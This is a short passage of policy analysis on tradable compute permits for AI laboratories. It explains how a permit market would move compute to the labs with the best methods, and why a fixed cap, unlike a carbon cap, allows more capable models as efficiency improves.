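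Governments could instead issue a fixed number of compute permits and let laboratories trade them. The permit price would then act as a common shadow price. A laboratory that found a better method could get more out of each permit than its rivals, so it could outbid them. Compute would move to the laboratories with the best methods, which would lower the cap's cost to the industry but raise the capability possible under the cap.

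The risk from compute depends on what developers can make with it, so a fixed number of permits would allow more capable models every year as developers became more efficient. Carbon permits do not have this weakness, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage however much a factory produced while emitting it. A more efficient factory therefore cannot increase the harm that a fixed cap allows.
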